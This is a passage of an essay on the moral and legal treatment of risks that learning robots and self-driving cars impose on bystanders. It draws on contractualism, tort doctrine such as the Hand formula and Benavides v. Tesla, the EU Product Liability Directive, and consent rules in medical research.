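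Paying only for actual deaths costs less to administer, but the person the money is meant for is dead by the time it is paid. Nozick suggests that people could sell the right to this payment while alive, for at most its expected value, here $9.40. This gives everybody something in advance, but it also makes the figure look like a price. Goodall warns against reading it that way, since paying $9.4 million does not entitle anyone to kill a person. He suggests that the value of a life should rise steeply as death becomes more likely.

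Compensation after the fact also denies the victim a chance to negotiate. Nozick distinguishes full compensation, which is just enough to leave the victim no worse off, from the amount she would have demanded if someone had asked her first. A company that pays only the lower amount keeps the whole profit, including any share she might have negotiated.

Some companies cannot pay for the harm they might cause. Nozick is reluctant to forbid people an activity merely because they lack money or insurance, since many of them would never hurt anyone. He suggests that when society forbids someone an ordinary and important activity, such as driving for a person with epilepsy, those who gain safety should compensate that person for the disadvantage. In his view, they owe nothing to a manufacturer who wants to use an unusually dangerous process. Training robots among pedestrians looks more like the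 manufacturer's case, so a city could refuse to allow an uninsured start-up to do it and owe the company no compensation.

**Reciprocity.** Nozick discusses a proposal by Charles Fried that people would agree to a pool of normal risks. Each person may impose them on others in pursuit of his own ends, and in return lets others impose them on him. Nozick objects that a child who dies from such a risk never gets her turn. The arrangement suits motorists better than robot companies. The founder may walk the same streets as everyone else, but the pedestrians have no fleets with which to endanger her in return. (Courts face the same imbalance under the name of nonreciprocal risk.)

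### Judging prospects beforehand or harm afterwards

Contractualists try to protect individuals without giving anyone a veto. In T. M. Scanlon's version, an action is right if it follows a principle that no single person could reasonably reject. One person's complaint can't be added to another's, so sparing any number of people a headache cannot justify letting one person die.

Contractualists disagree about risk because a person's complaint looks very different before and after the event. Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, illustrates this with a case in which a virus will kill a million children unless they get one of three vaccines. Rüger (2018) retells the case in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*.

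| Vaccine | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Every child survives, but each has one paralysed leg |
| 2 | Each child has a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying |
| 3 | 999,000 children survive unharmed, and 1,000 children already known by name die |

Under the ex post approach, we judge each vaccine by its outcome. About 1,000 children will die under Vaccine 2, and a dead child's complaint is stronger than that of a child with a paralysed leg, so we should choose Vaccine 1. Under the ex ante approach, which Frick defends, we judge each vaccine by the prospects it gives each child beforehand. Suppose full health is worth 10 to one child, Ann, life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0. Vaccine 1 gives her 8, and Vaccine 2 gives her an expected 0.999 × 10 = 9.99. Anyone who cared only about Ann would choose Vaccine 2, and the same is true for every other child. Even if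 a child died, the doctors could tell her family that they had done what was best for her given what they knew. Vaccine 1 is better than Vaccine 3 on both approaches. Scanlon originally took the ex post approach, but has since changed his position and credits Frick's work.

Rüger finds Frick's argument seductive and rejects it, because the ex ante verdict can depend on ignorance. In his main example, a villain holds 26 hostages in glass boxes. You must let him either shoot the one box that won't stop a bullet, killing the person inside, or shoot the other 25, which will leave each occupant slightly disfigured, at 9.5 on a scale where full health is 10. If you can see that Zeta is in the weak box, both approaches tell you to save her. Now make the boxes opaque. Killing the person in the weak box gives each hostage an expected value of

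(25/26) × 10 = 9.62

and shooting the other boxes gives

(25/26) × 9.5 + (1/26) × 10 = 9.52

so the ex ante approach recommends the killing. Rüger cannot see why painting the boxes should matter.

A robot company's equivalent of the opaque box is a test it didn't run. Suppose its sensors often miss wheelchair users. If the company knows this, wheelchair users have a strong complaint against the trial. If it has never checked, each resident seems to face the same tiny risk, and nobody's complaint looks serious. Frick partly answers this problem by allowing a decision-maker to rely on ignorance only when finding out would cost more than it could justifiably be expected to spend. A company that could have tested its sensors on a wheelchair for a few hundred dollars could not use that excuse.

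The ex post approach has the opposite fault. *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (2012) describes a dilemma in which objections based on actual outcomes (ex post) make most public policy hard to justify, since someone usually dies as a result, while objections based on expected outcomes (ex ante) threaten to turn contractualism into ordinary cost-benefit analysis. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* adds that the ex ante approach cannot explain why victims of a useful but risky practice should be compensated. If the trial was justified to a pedestrian beforehand, it is hard to see what complaint she has if it injures her.

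### A million people and ten lives

Suppose robots learn on the streets of a city of a million people. The learning adds one in a million to each person's risk of death, and what the robots learn saves ten lives later. On average, the learning kills one person. If the risks are independent, the chance that it kills at least one person is about 63 per cent.

In the first case, the ten people come from the same million, and everyone is equally likely to be among them. Each person's risk of death then rises by one in a million and later falls by ten in a million. Equal weight permits the trial because ten is more than one. Hansson's rule permits it because each person gains more than she risks, and risks and benefits are shared equally. The ex ante approach also permits it. Like the child in Fried's pool, the person who dies while the robots are learning never gets the benefit, but her prospects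 were as good as anyone else's.

Now suppose the company sells the trained robots only in other places, so all ten survivors live elsewhere. People in the first city bear the added risk and get no benefit. Weighing everyone's harm equally still permits the trial, because it doesn't matter who the ten are. Giving extra weight to harm to the exposed people rules out the trial only if that weight is above 10. Hansson's rule forbids the trial unless the city gets something comparable in return, such as the use of machines that other cities tested on their own streets.

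The ex ante approach depends on how many people share the benefit:

| The ten survivors come from | Each of those people gains | Each exposed person risks | Stronger claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 people in great danger | 1 in 100 | 1 in a million | Those who may be saved |
| 10 million people | 1 in a million | 1 in a million | Neither |
| 100 million people | 1 in 10 million | 1 in a million | Those exposed |

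So it permits the trial in the first row and forbids it in the last, although the trial saves ten people in both and the exposed people are in the same position. It makes sense that someone in great danger has a strong claim to help. But it is odd that saving ten people should no longer justify the trial merely because nobody could tell in advance who they would be.

If we judge by the outcome, every version is a tie, because someone dies either way. Breaking the tie takes a further principle, such as letting the larger number decide. Thomson would distinguish the two kinds of death, because she holds that people have a claim not to be killed but no claim to be saved. On her view, only the person the robot kills has had a claim infringed. This does not settle the matter, because she also thinks it is permissible to divert the tram in the trolley problem.

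Walen (2020), in *Risks and weak aggregation*, argues that no single approach suits every case. Judging beforehand is right when the claims of everyone affected favor the same choice at the time of the decision. This is true of the city whose own inhabitants are saved, but not of the city that takes the risk for strangers, because the inhabitants and the strangers want different things from the start.

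A food delivery robot is more likely to save time than lives. At the American values, saving ten seconds is worth about 3.7 cents and the added risk costs a resident $9.40, so she would have to receive about 254 meals, each ten seconds sooner, before the trial was worth it to her. A frequent customer might receive that many within a year, but a neighbour who never orders would receive none. Under equal weighting, the customers' saved time would outweigh a death after about 254 million deliveries. Contractualists who judge outcomes would reject that trade-off however many deliveries there were.

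### Harm to the agent itself

All these arguments treat a broken robot as its owner's loss. That would be a mistake only if the robot had welfare, meaning that its life could go better or worse for the robot itself. Philosophers disagree about what welfare requires. Many, in the tradition of Jeremy Bentham and Peter Singer, hold that it requires sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure or suffer. Others think that desires might be enough, even without feelings. A penalty of −10 for falling over is not evidence of suffering, since it is a number that training uses to adjust the policy. It is less clear whether a policy that reliably avoids falls amounts to a desire not to fall. No agreed test exists for sentience or desire in a machine. If a robot did have welfare, its injuries could no longer count as a risk the owner had chosen to run. The robot didn't agree to explore and takes no share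 of the profits, so its position would be closer to the bystander's.

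## How tort law weighs harm to others against harm to oneself

A company that injures a pedestrian may have to compensate her even if philosophers disagree about how much her injury should count. Tort law covers claims for compensation between people who may have no contract with each other. After an accident, the usual claim is negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. According to Hylton's *Duty in Tort Law*, textbooks divide such a claim into four parts: the company owed the pedestrian a duty to take care, it breached that duty, the breach caused her injury, and the law compensates injuries of that kind. Courts weigh harm against cost when deciding whether the company breached its duty.

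### The Hand formula

The best-known test for a breach comes from the American judge Learned Hand. In January 1944, a barge carrying flour broke loose in New York harbour after a tug's crew had rearranged its mooring lines. It drifted into a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in it, and sank. The barge owner's employee might have noticed the leak in time, but he had been away for about 21 hours. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (Hand, 1947), the question was whether the owner was partly to blame. Hand wrote P for the probability of an accident, L for the loss it would cause and B for the burden of preventing it. Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

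B < P × L

Hand concluded that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours, so the owner could recover only part of its loss. The formula does not specify whose loss L includes. Most states' standard jury instructions leave out the formula, so most American juries never hear it, but *Misalignments in Tort Law* points out that courts often make some such comparison anyway.

Suppose a delivery company could slow its robots near crowds. For each robot, this would cost 100 in late meals and prevent expected harm of 80 to pedestrians and 40 to the robot.

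| Harm that the court counts | Cost of slowing down | Harm prevented | Negligent not to slow down? |
|---|---|---|---|
| To pedestrians only | 100 | 80 | No |
| To pedestrians and the robot | 100 | 120 | Yes |

American courts have usually counted only harm to others, so the company would not be negligent. It would also have no reason of its own to slow down, since it would spend 100 to save 40. Pedestrians would bear the expected harm of 80 without compensation. Leaving the robot out of the calculation therefore gives pedestrians less protection here, even though it seems to put people first.

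### Cooter and Porat's case for counting own damage

Cooter and Porat (2000), in *Does Risk to Oneself Increase the Care Owed to Others?*, argue that courts should count harm to oneself as well as harm to others. Their example is a driver whose seat belt is broken. Slowing from 30 to 25 miles per hour would cost him 100 in lost time and prevent expected harm of 75 to himself and 75 to others. A court that counts only harm to others would let him drive at 30, because 100 is more than 75. Adding the harm to himself raises the total to 150, so he would have to slow down.

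They suggest that judges start with the precaution's cost to the injurer, subtract what it saves him, and compare this net burden with the harm to others. John's net burden is 100 − 75 = 25, well below 75. The robot company's is 100 − 40 = 60, which is below 80. This gives the same answer as adding the two harms together, but the reasoning is easier to accept because courts already let a company cite the cost of a precaution. If the precaution also saves the company money on repairs, a court that ignores the saving overstates the company's burden.

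For a precaution that a company either takes or doesn't, the choice between the two methods matters only when B is larger than either party's expected harm but smaller than the two combined. If B is less than the expected harm to the owner, the owner will take the precaution anyway, and if B is less than the expected harm to others, the usual test already requires it. For precautions that come in degrees, such as speed, Cooter and Porat show that the usual test generally sets the standard too low.

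They find the omission throughout American law. The second Restatement of Torts, an influential summary of court decisions, defines negligence by the risk of harm "to another". In a 1993 case about a ship and a Milwaukee berth that had damaged each other, Judge Richard Posner applied the formula to the city's conduct without mentioning the danger to the city's own berth. The law may be shifting. A 1999 draft of the third Restatement made both kinds of risk relevant, and the final text refers to "any harm that may ensue". Luppi, Parisi and Pi have since found that the ordinary negligence rule produces too little care in what they call double-edged torts, where people don't know in advance whether they will be the injurer or the victim, and they too propose changing the standard.

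Own damage does enter the usual calculation when protecting someone else would cause more of it. Cooter and Porat mention a police officer making an arrest, for whom the cost of taking more care with the suspect is often more danger to himself. The two invented delivery policies from the discussion of cost limits work the same way. Per thousand trips, policy A had 16 more falls than policy B, 70 fewer meals on time and 14 fewer contacts with pedestrians. If a fall costs $500 and a late meal $10, choosing A costs the company

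16 × 500 + 70 × 10 = $8,700

A court would find B negligent only if the average contact did more than about $621 (8,700/14) of harm. Nearly all of that threshold comes from damage to the robot. So if courts ignore damage to a company's own robot when it is a reason to take care, but count it when it is a reason not to, counting it can only reduce the care the company owes to bystanders.

### The case against

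Many legal philosophers see negligence as a wrong that one person does to another. On that view, it is strange for a pedestrian to win her case because the robot was also in danger. If the company used a cheaper robot, with expected damage of 10 instead of 40, slowing down would prevent only 90 of harm. The company would then no longer be negligent, although pedestrians would be in just as much danger. Cooter and Porat accept such results. They think a bank should take more precautions against robbers than a grocer should because it has more money to lose, which gives the grocer's staff less protection than the bank's.

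A company could also reduce its duty by protecting the robot separately. In a second version of the seat-belt example, John's belt works but he doesn't fasten it. Cooter and Porat would not hold him liable for driving at 30, because the least burdensome way to prevent harm overall was to fasten the belt and still drive at 30. By the same reasoning, if a padded shell would protect the robot for almost nothing, the company should fit the shell and carry on as before, and the comparison for pedestrians goes back to 80 against 100.

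Courts would also have difficulty estimating how much danger the defendant was in, and defendants would have a reason to understate it. Cooter and Porat reply that even an understated figure is better than treating the danger as zero.

The net-burden argument seems right as a correction to the formula, since a company should not be able to count its costs and leave out its savings. But it protects bystanders only when their interests happen to coincide with the owner's. Someone who accepts the moral case for giving a bystander's injury extra weight could get the same result directly. At any weight above 1.25, the 80 of harm to pedestrians counts as more than 100, and the company is negligent regardless of the robot's value.

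### Nonreciprocal risk and abnormally dangerous activities

*Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* argues that when victims have no dealings with the injurer, the Hand formula does little to control how much of a risky activity people do, or how risky a way of doing it they choose. Under the formula, a company that takes every precaution worth its cost pays nothing for the injuries that still happen, whether it runs ten robots or ten thousand.

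George Fletcher proposed a different basis for liability in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972). He argued that a victim should receive compensation if the defendant exposed her to a nonreciprocal risk, meaning a greater and different kind of risk than she imposed on him. If a plane falls on a house, the pilot owes compensation to the people inside because they never put him in comparable danger. He owes it regardless of the social value of flying. Two pilots who collide in the air have exposed each other to much the same risk, so neither owes the other anything unless one added to the danger, for example by flying carelessly.

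Under this test, a robot company would have to compensate the pedestrians its robots injure, however careful it was, because pedestrians pose no comparable danger to the company's people. Cars are harder to classify. Two motorists endanger each other about equally, and that may still be true when one of the cars drives itself competently. It is less likely to be true when one is a test car with unproven software, and a pedestrian such as Elaine Herzberg in Tempe poses almost no danger to the company testing the car. Fletcher would excuse a defendant who could not have known about the risk, but a company that sends out a machine to try actions with uncertain results knows about the risk.

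The closest thing in existing law is strict liability, or liability without proof of carelessness, for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. Under the Third Restatement of Torts, the activity must create a highly significant risk even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. A small delivery robot moving at walking pace would probably not be dangerous enough to qualify. A heavy car being tested with new software at 40 miles per hour is more dangerous, but driving is common, so a court would have to treat testing as a separate activity to impose strict liability. The company could also argue that reasonable care does reduce the danger, for instance by doing more of the learning in simulation, but then failing to take that care looks like ordinary negligence.

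### Whether learning excuses the risk

Tort law makes little allowance for human learners. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), a woman on her third driving lesson hit a lamp post and broke her instructor's kneecap. England's Court of Appeal held her to the standard of a competent driver, and Lord Denning wrote that a learner's "incompetent best is not good enough". American courts generally treat beginners at dangerous activities the same way. Being more lenient towards a machine would be odd, because its owner decides where it practises and can copy what it learns to a whole fleet.

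A company could argue instead that its robot's learning is valuable, so a precaution that stops it imposes a greater burden. The second Restatement permits this argument because it weighs the risk against the "utility of the act". Suppose slowing down near crowds would also mean losing information worth 50. The burden would rise to 150, and the company would not be negligent even if the court counted damage to the robot.

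But only information that the company could not get more safely elsewhere should count. If a warehouse test costing 10 would provide information worth 45 of the 50, the burden is 100 + 10 + 5 = 115, and omitting the precaution is again negligent under the broader count. A court would also have to ask who benefits from the information, since the formula treats the company's profit and safer streets alike.

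A benefit may justify taking a risk without cancelling the duty to pay for the damage. In *Vincent v. Lake Erie Transportation Co.* (1910), a crew kept their ship tied to a dock during a storm, and the waves drove it against the dock. The Minnesota Supreme Court thought the crew had acted prudently, but it still made the shipowner pay $500 for the damage. The case is an inexact precedent, because the crew deliberately used someone else's dock to save their ship, whereas a company whose robot explores creates only a chance of injury. Still, if exploration is worth more than the harm it does, the company can compensate the people it injures and remain better off.

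### Waivers and the extension of product liability to bystanders

An injured person's relationship to a machine affects what she can claim. Under the doctrine of assumption of risk, someone who knowingly accepts a danger may lose part or all of her claim. A robotaxi passenger may have accepted terms of service, and a paid tester may have signed a waiver, though courts don't enforce every waiver. A bystander has not signed one, and a contract between a company and its customers cannot take away her rights. Her own carelessness, such as crossing against a red light, may still reduce her compensation.

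Bystanders used to be at a disadvantage in product liability because they had no contract with the seller. Strict product liability makes a manufacturer responsible for injuries from a defective product without proof of negligence, and it grew partly out of the promises sellers make to buyers. When the second Restatement of Torts adopted it in 1965, it took no position on whether the rule covered people who were neither users nor consumers.

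The California Supreme Court extended strict product liability to bystanders in *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969). A Rambler, apparently with a defective drive shaft, had crossed the road and hit another car, and the court let the people from the other car sue the manufacturer. It wrote that "bystanders should be entitled to greater protection than the consumer or user", because buyers can inspect a car or choose a reputable manufacturer and bystanders cannot. This reasoning is close to the moral argument from choice, but the court gave bystanders only the same claim that users had.

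### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside a parked Chevrolet Tahoe near a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida. George McGee was approaching in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers and controls the car's speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) describes the crash. McGee was pressing the accelerator, which took the car to 62 miles per hour, above Autopilot's limit of 45 for that road. He dropped his phone and reached for it. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it did not brake or sound a warning. It went through the junction and hit the Tahoe, which struck the couple, killing Benavides and seriously injuring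 Angulo.

Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment* notes that the case was the first of its kind in which the victim was a third party. In the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash, Tesla blamed the driver, who had been drinking, and the jury cleared the company. Tesla blamed the driver again in this case, but the driver was not the one seeking compensation.

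The plaintiffs argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it called unsuitable in its own manual, and did too little to make them pay attention. Over three months, the car had locked McGee out of Autopilot 23 times for ignoring warnings. He could restore it by shifting into park and back into drive.

Judge Beth Bloom let the claims over defective design and inadequate warnings go to trial. She noted that Florida courts regularly let bystanders sue a manufacturer for failing to warn someone else. But she dismissed a claim for negligent misrepresentation, since Florida law requires the injured person to have relied on the false statement, and nothing showed that Benavides or Angulo relied on Tesla's claims about Autopilot. If false advertising makes a driver overconfident, the person he hits cannot bring this particular claim.

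In August 2025, the jury assigned 67 per cent of the fault to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla. The table combines figures from Hanson Bridgett (2025) and Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Angulo's full loss is calculated from Tesla's share.

| | Full loss | Tesla's share |
|---|---|---|
| Death of Benavides | $59 million | $19.5 million |
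| Injuries to Angulo | $70 million | $23.1 million |
| Punitive damages | – | $200 million |
| Total against Tesla | – | About $243 million |

McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs for an undisclosed amount.

Florida allows punitive damages against a carmaker only if it showed a reckless disregard for human life equivalent to manslaughter. The plaintiffs alleged that Tesla put off fixing known problems so that its cars could collect more data to improve the product. Judge Bloom let the jury consider punitive damages because it could find that Tesla had disregarded human life "for the sake of developing their product and maximizing profit". On that view, a company's wish to learn from its cars can count against it, as a motive for leaving other people in danger.

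The case bears on exploration because Tesla allegedly kept collecting data from a system it knew drivers were misusing, though Autopilot did not explore on its own the way a reinforcement learning agent does. The case does not establish that releasing unfinished software is itself a defect. Bloom excluded an expert's opinion that Tesla was wrong to supply beta, or test, software, and the size of the award does not show which argument persuaded the jury.

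Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending. In the *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), business groups argue that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and that such verdicts will lead manufacturers to leave out new safety features. They add that automatic braking for hazards outside the lane would cause false alarms and rear-end collisions. That concern about braking is reasonable, but it doesn't apply to keeping Autopilot off unsuitable roads. According to the plaintiffs' experts, General Motors was already restricting its own system in this way.

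Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that punishing Tesla makes no sense when the jury mainly blamed the driver. But a company can be responsible for a third of an accident and still have acted recklessly. Electrek reports that three state attorneys general have asked the court to reverse the verdict or limit punitive damages to three times the compensation. Based on Tesla's share of the compensation, that limit would be about $128 million, bringing the total to about $170 million.

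Tesla has settled other cases before trial. The Chinese report *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (IT之家, 2026) mentions a June 2026 settlement over a pedestrian's death involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving software. Settlements may compensate families sooner, but they mean no court rules on what the company owed people outside the car.

### The European Union's rules for products that keep learning

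The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (EU 2024/2853) applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. "Put into service" covers robots that a company builds and operates itself without selling them. The robot in the October 2026 Tallinn crash was already in use, so the 1985 directive applies to it.

Under the new rules, software is a product, and a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect. In applying this test, courts must consider the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning after release. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this causes. Manufacturers can normally escape liability if the defect probably arose after release, but not if it comes from software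 or updates within their control. A company that still controls its robot's software therefore cannot defend itself by showing that the robot learned to push people only after it left the factory.

Under the directive, any natural person who suffers covered damage may claim, including a bystander who never bought or used the product, and a manufacturer cannot exclude this liability by contract. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm and some damage to property, but not damage to the defective product itself, so the owner of a broken robot has to seek the cost of repairs under the sales contract or other law.

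Under the directive, a third party's contribution to an accident does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the victim, although the manufacturer may be able to recover some of the money from that party. Under such a rule, Tesla would have owed the full $129 million in compensation implied by the Florida jury's figures, instead of $42.6 million. The directive does not provide for punitive damages.

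Bystanders seldom have access to a robot's records. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company fails to comply, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the company can still rebut that presumption.

Manufacturers have a defence that could matter a good deal for exploration. Unless a member state has removed it, they can avoid liability if the scientific and technical knowledge available at release, or while they still controlled the product, could not have revealed the defect. The test is what anyone could have discovered, not what the company knew, so a company that never checked whether its sensors miss wheelchair users could not use this defence.

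## Consent rules in medical research and in AI testing

Tort law deals mainly with injuries that have already happened, while research ethics requires permission beforehand, but only from some of the people at risk. The Nuremberg Code of 1947, written after Nazi doctors experimented on prisoners, made the subject's voluntary consent essential. Modern rules still centre on a volunteer who reads about the risks and signs a form.

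The main American rules, known as the Common Rule, define a human subject as a living person whose information or samples a researcher obtains. If a study endangers someone but collects nothing from or about her, researchers don't have to ask for her consent. *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?* notes that American rules set no specific limit on the risk to such people.

### People a study can harm without enrolling them

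In some HIV trials, participants stop taking their medication so that researchers can see whether an experimental treatment keeps the virus down. If the virus returns, they can infect their sexual partners. *Risk to Nonparticipants in HIV Remission Studies With Treatment Interruption* (Eyal and Deeks, 2019) introduces a set of articles that includes a case where this happened. Partners normally don't hear about the risk or how to reduce it. Some participants have a small chance of a cure, but the interruption cannot directly benefit their partners.

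A trial design can be fair to a participant but bad for his partner. In *How to Address the Risk of HIV Transmission in Remission Studies*, Eyal (2019) gives the example of a participant who receives a placebo. He gives up a very small chance of a cure but avoids the experimental drug's side effects, so he is probably no worse off. His partner is somewhat worse off, because he has no chance of becoming less infectious and her health doesn't benefit from his avoiding the side effects.

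The philosopher Daniel Hausman describes a more dramatic case in *Third-Party Risks in Research* (2007). Doctors at the University of Wisconsin wanted to transplant a monkey's liver into a dying patient to keep him alive until a human liver became available. The patient had little to lose, but the transplant might have introduced a new infectious disease into the human population. Once the ethics board had assurances that others knew about this wider danger, it considered only the risk to the patient, as its rules required.

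### How much risk to allow, and who should decide

The bioethicist Jonathan Kimmelman drew attention to this gap in a 2005 article on research and bystanders. His later account appears in OHRP's *Review of Third-Party Research Risk* (2021), the record of a workshop held by the US Office for Human Research Protections. He defines bystander risk as the prospect that research activities will directly harm identifiable people or groups other than the subjects. This excludes harm from the research's findings. He proposes that ethics boards ask whether a study puts bystanders at risk and whether anyone is already managing that risk effectively. If nobody is, the board should assess the researchers' own plan and have it revised. It could also require them to inform the community, ask bystanders for consent or, in some cases, abandon the study.

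The word "identifiable" caused disagreement at the workshop. David Resnik, a bioethicist at the National Institutes of Health, wanted to keep it because protecting people nobody can identify starts to resemble making policy for the whole public. Seema Shah, a professor of medical ethics, replied that participants' behaviour also creates risks for people who cannot be identified. Her view suits robot testing better, since a company can rarely identify the pedestrians its robot will meet.

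Hausman agrees that bystanders need protection but thinks ethics boards are the wrong bodies to provide it. The boards have no way to make general policy, and they review only research on human subjects, although a laboratory working on plants or nanotechnology can endanger people too. Protecting bystanders may also conflict with protecting participants. He argues that people who have not consented need stricter protection than people who have, and a board responsible for both would probably apply the same standard to both groups. At the workshop he still expected boards to do the job badly, but asked what other institution could do it.

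The workshop's main example of how much risk to allow was a proposal to infect volunteers with the Zika virus. In 2017, the National Institutes of Health asked a group of advisers whether to fund it. The volunteers could accept the risk to themselves, but nobody knew how long they could infect others, and Zika can harm a fetus. The advisers wanted the risk to bystanders to be near zero and recommended against going ahead.

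Holly Fernandez Lynch, who teaches medical ethics at the University of Pennsylvania, pointed out at the workshop that a "near zero" limit on risk would give bystanders more protection than some participants get. When American researchers enrol people under a waiver of consent, the study may normally carry no more than "minimal risk", meaning the risks of daily life. She saw no reason to give bystanders more protection than that. Tort law is looser still and allows any reasonable risk. Standards that Shah, Fernandez Lynch and others published in 2020 for deliberately infecting volunteers with the COVID-19 virus fall between these positions. Under them, researchers should minimise the risk to bystanders, justify it by the value of the research, and keep it below an upper limit. Shah would add special caution about unfamiliar dangers, because people don't know how to protect themselves.

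When a risk is spread thinly over many people, a limit on the expected number of deaths would catch harm that a limit on each person's risk misses. In the invented city, robots learning on the streets add one in a million to each resident's risk of death. More than 7,000 pedestrians die on American roads each year, about twenty per million people, so the added risk is well within that of daily life. The minimal-risk standard would therefore allow the trial, even though it kills one person on average. *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm*, by the US government advisory committee SACHRP, recommends that ethics boards examine risks to non-subjects only when they are greater than minimal, so a board following this advice would not review the trial.

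### When a bystander gets a veto

In 2018, Eyal and three co-authors argued for a procedural approach to nonparticipants. In the 2019 article, he proposes that, until there is a complete theory, a protective measure should be required if it helps bystanders substantially, imposes little burden, and involves no separate wrong such as a breach of privacy. In HIV trials, that means offering a participant's stable partner advice, preventive drugs, and the right to refuse the participant's enrolment. Casual partners, whom researchers usually cannot contact, would get no veto.

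*Ethical considerations for HIV remission clinical research* argues, on the contrary, that seeking out partners for consent is probably too difficult. Contact from researchers could cause conflict in a relationship, a participant may not name every partner, and the prospect of such contact could deter people from joining the trial. A third possibility is to make consent unnecessary by isolating infected volunteers until they are no longer contagious, as *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries* describes. Isolation brings the risk to others close to zero but is hard on the volunteers.

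A robot in an enclosed test area is isolated in the same sense, without any hardship to a volunteer. Eyal's distinction is still useful once the robot is on the pavement. A parking attendant who works on its route, or a family living beside its depot, is more like a stable partner than a casual one. The company can find these people, they meet the robot most often, and asking them takes little effort. It is harder to say whether each of them should have a veto, since one family could then stop a trial that its neighbours wanted.

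### Three principles for testing in public

In *Three Principles for Testing Safety-Critical Robotics and AI In Public*, Millar and Heppner (2023) point out that even in the worst months of the COVID-19 pandemic, vaccines were tested for safety before they were released to the public, whereas companies test cars and social media algorithms on people who do not know they are part of a test. Millar and Heppner call a technology safety-critical if using it poses significant risks to people's physical or mental wellbeing, even if its maker calls it something else, as a carmaker may when it describes driver assistance as a convenience feature. They take their three principles for public testing from medical research.

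For consent to be informed, people should know that they are subjects of an experiment, what it is for and what risks it carries, and they should have a meaningful chance to opt out. The usual user agreement would not be enough.

**Standard of care.** A medical trial may not withhold an effective treatment to test a new one unless evidence suggests the new one is at least as good. Millar and Heppner apply this rule to the crash in Tempe, where Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking. They regard that braking as the standard of care owed to everyone on the road.

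Drug companies must report serious adverse reactions. Developers of robots and AI could report serious harms in the same way, and the industry could agree on a level of harm at which testing stops. People would also learn from published reports what they were consenting to.

Millar and Heppner discuss consent first, but the other two principles, the standard of care and reporting, do more for bystanders because they apply even if nobody has asked for a bystander's consent. The standard of care is especially useful because it requires no agreement about how much risk is reasonable. A company only has to leave working safeguards in place or show that its replacements are as good. This principle helps less where no standard exists, as with a new kind of pavement robot, though one could compare the robot with a human courier on foot. The United States already has reporting for crashes involving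 automated cars, but the mileage figures are missing, and a count of injuries is hard to interpret without them.

### Why nobody can ask everyone on the street

In *Mutual Benefit*, Goedicke, Chyi and colleagues (2024) accept that testing on public roads raises the same ethical issues as research on people. They also think some road testing is unavoidable. One Google car, for example, met a woman in an electric wheelchair chasing a duck with a broom, which no plausible simulation would have included. Passengers can consent before they get in, but it is not feasible to get consent from every person the car might meet.

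If a robot will pass 1,000 people in a day and each independently has a 99 per cent chance of consenting to the test, the chance that all of them consent is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 23,000. A clinical trial can proceed without the people who refuse, but a robot tested on a street cannot easily exclude a passer-by. Requiring everyone's consent would therefore effectively ban testing in busy places. That might be the right policy for a dangerous machine, but it would also stop a trial that made almost everyone safer.

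Goedicke and colleagues look for a model in emergency medicine. Paramedics cannot ask an unconscious patient to join a trial, so American rules let an ethics board approve the research without consent if the researchers consult the community and publish the results. Bystanders only partly resemble these patients. The rules require that the trial might directly benefit a patient who needs treatment, whereas a pedestrian needs nothing from the robot and is awake to refuse if asked. According to OHRP, Fernandez Lynch considered the emergency exception a poor analogy for bystanders.

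### What could replace individual consent

A sign saying that robots are learning in the area gives people a chance to be careful, which is one of the purposes Shah assigns to consent. The sign is most useful to people who can easily take another street. A resident with a walking frame may have no other route to the shops, so the sign warns her of the risk without giving her a way to refuse it.

A local vote gives residents a say before the risk begins, but customers who want quicker meals could outvote the few people most likely to get hurt. The philosopher Jonathan Herington said at the workshop that members of a community disagree about risks and benefits, and that a study cannot leave out a dissenter without stopping altogether. He suggested treating this as a question of justice, which means deciding which risks an individual may veto and whether anyone may end up worse off. Hausman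 pointed out that some communities have no authority structure and nobody to negotiate with. James Lavery, who works on global health ethics, complained that researchers often consult people only once the plan and the budget can no longer change.

Goedicke and colleagues argue that approval by a public authority provides much of what community consultation is meant to provide. An authority can also impose conditions that no pedestrian could negotiate, such as a speed limit or two operators in each car. But the authority has to know what it is approving, so a licence alone cannot count as the public's informed consent. Investigators listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of Uber's tests among the causes of the crash.

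Eyal wants researchers to plan for infections by arranging tests and access to treatment for any of the participants' partners they can reach. A robot company could similarly promise to pay medical bills without waiting for a court to decide fault. This would help an injured person more than a right to sue, although she would still have had no say in the risk.

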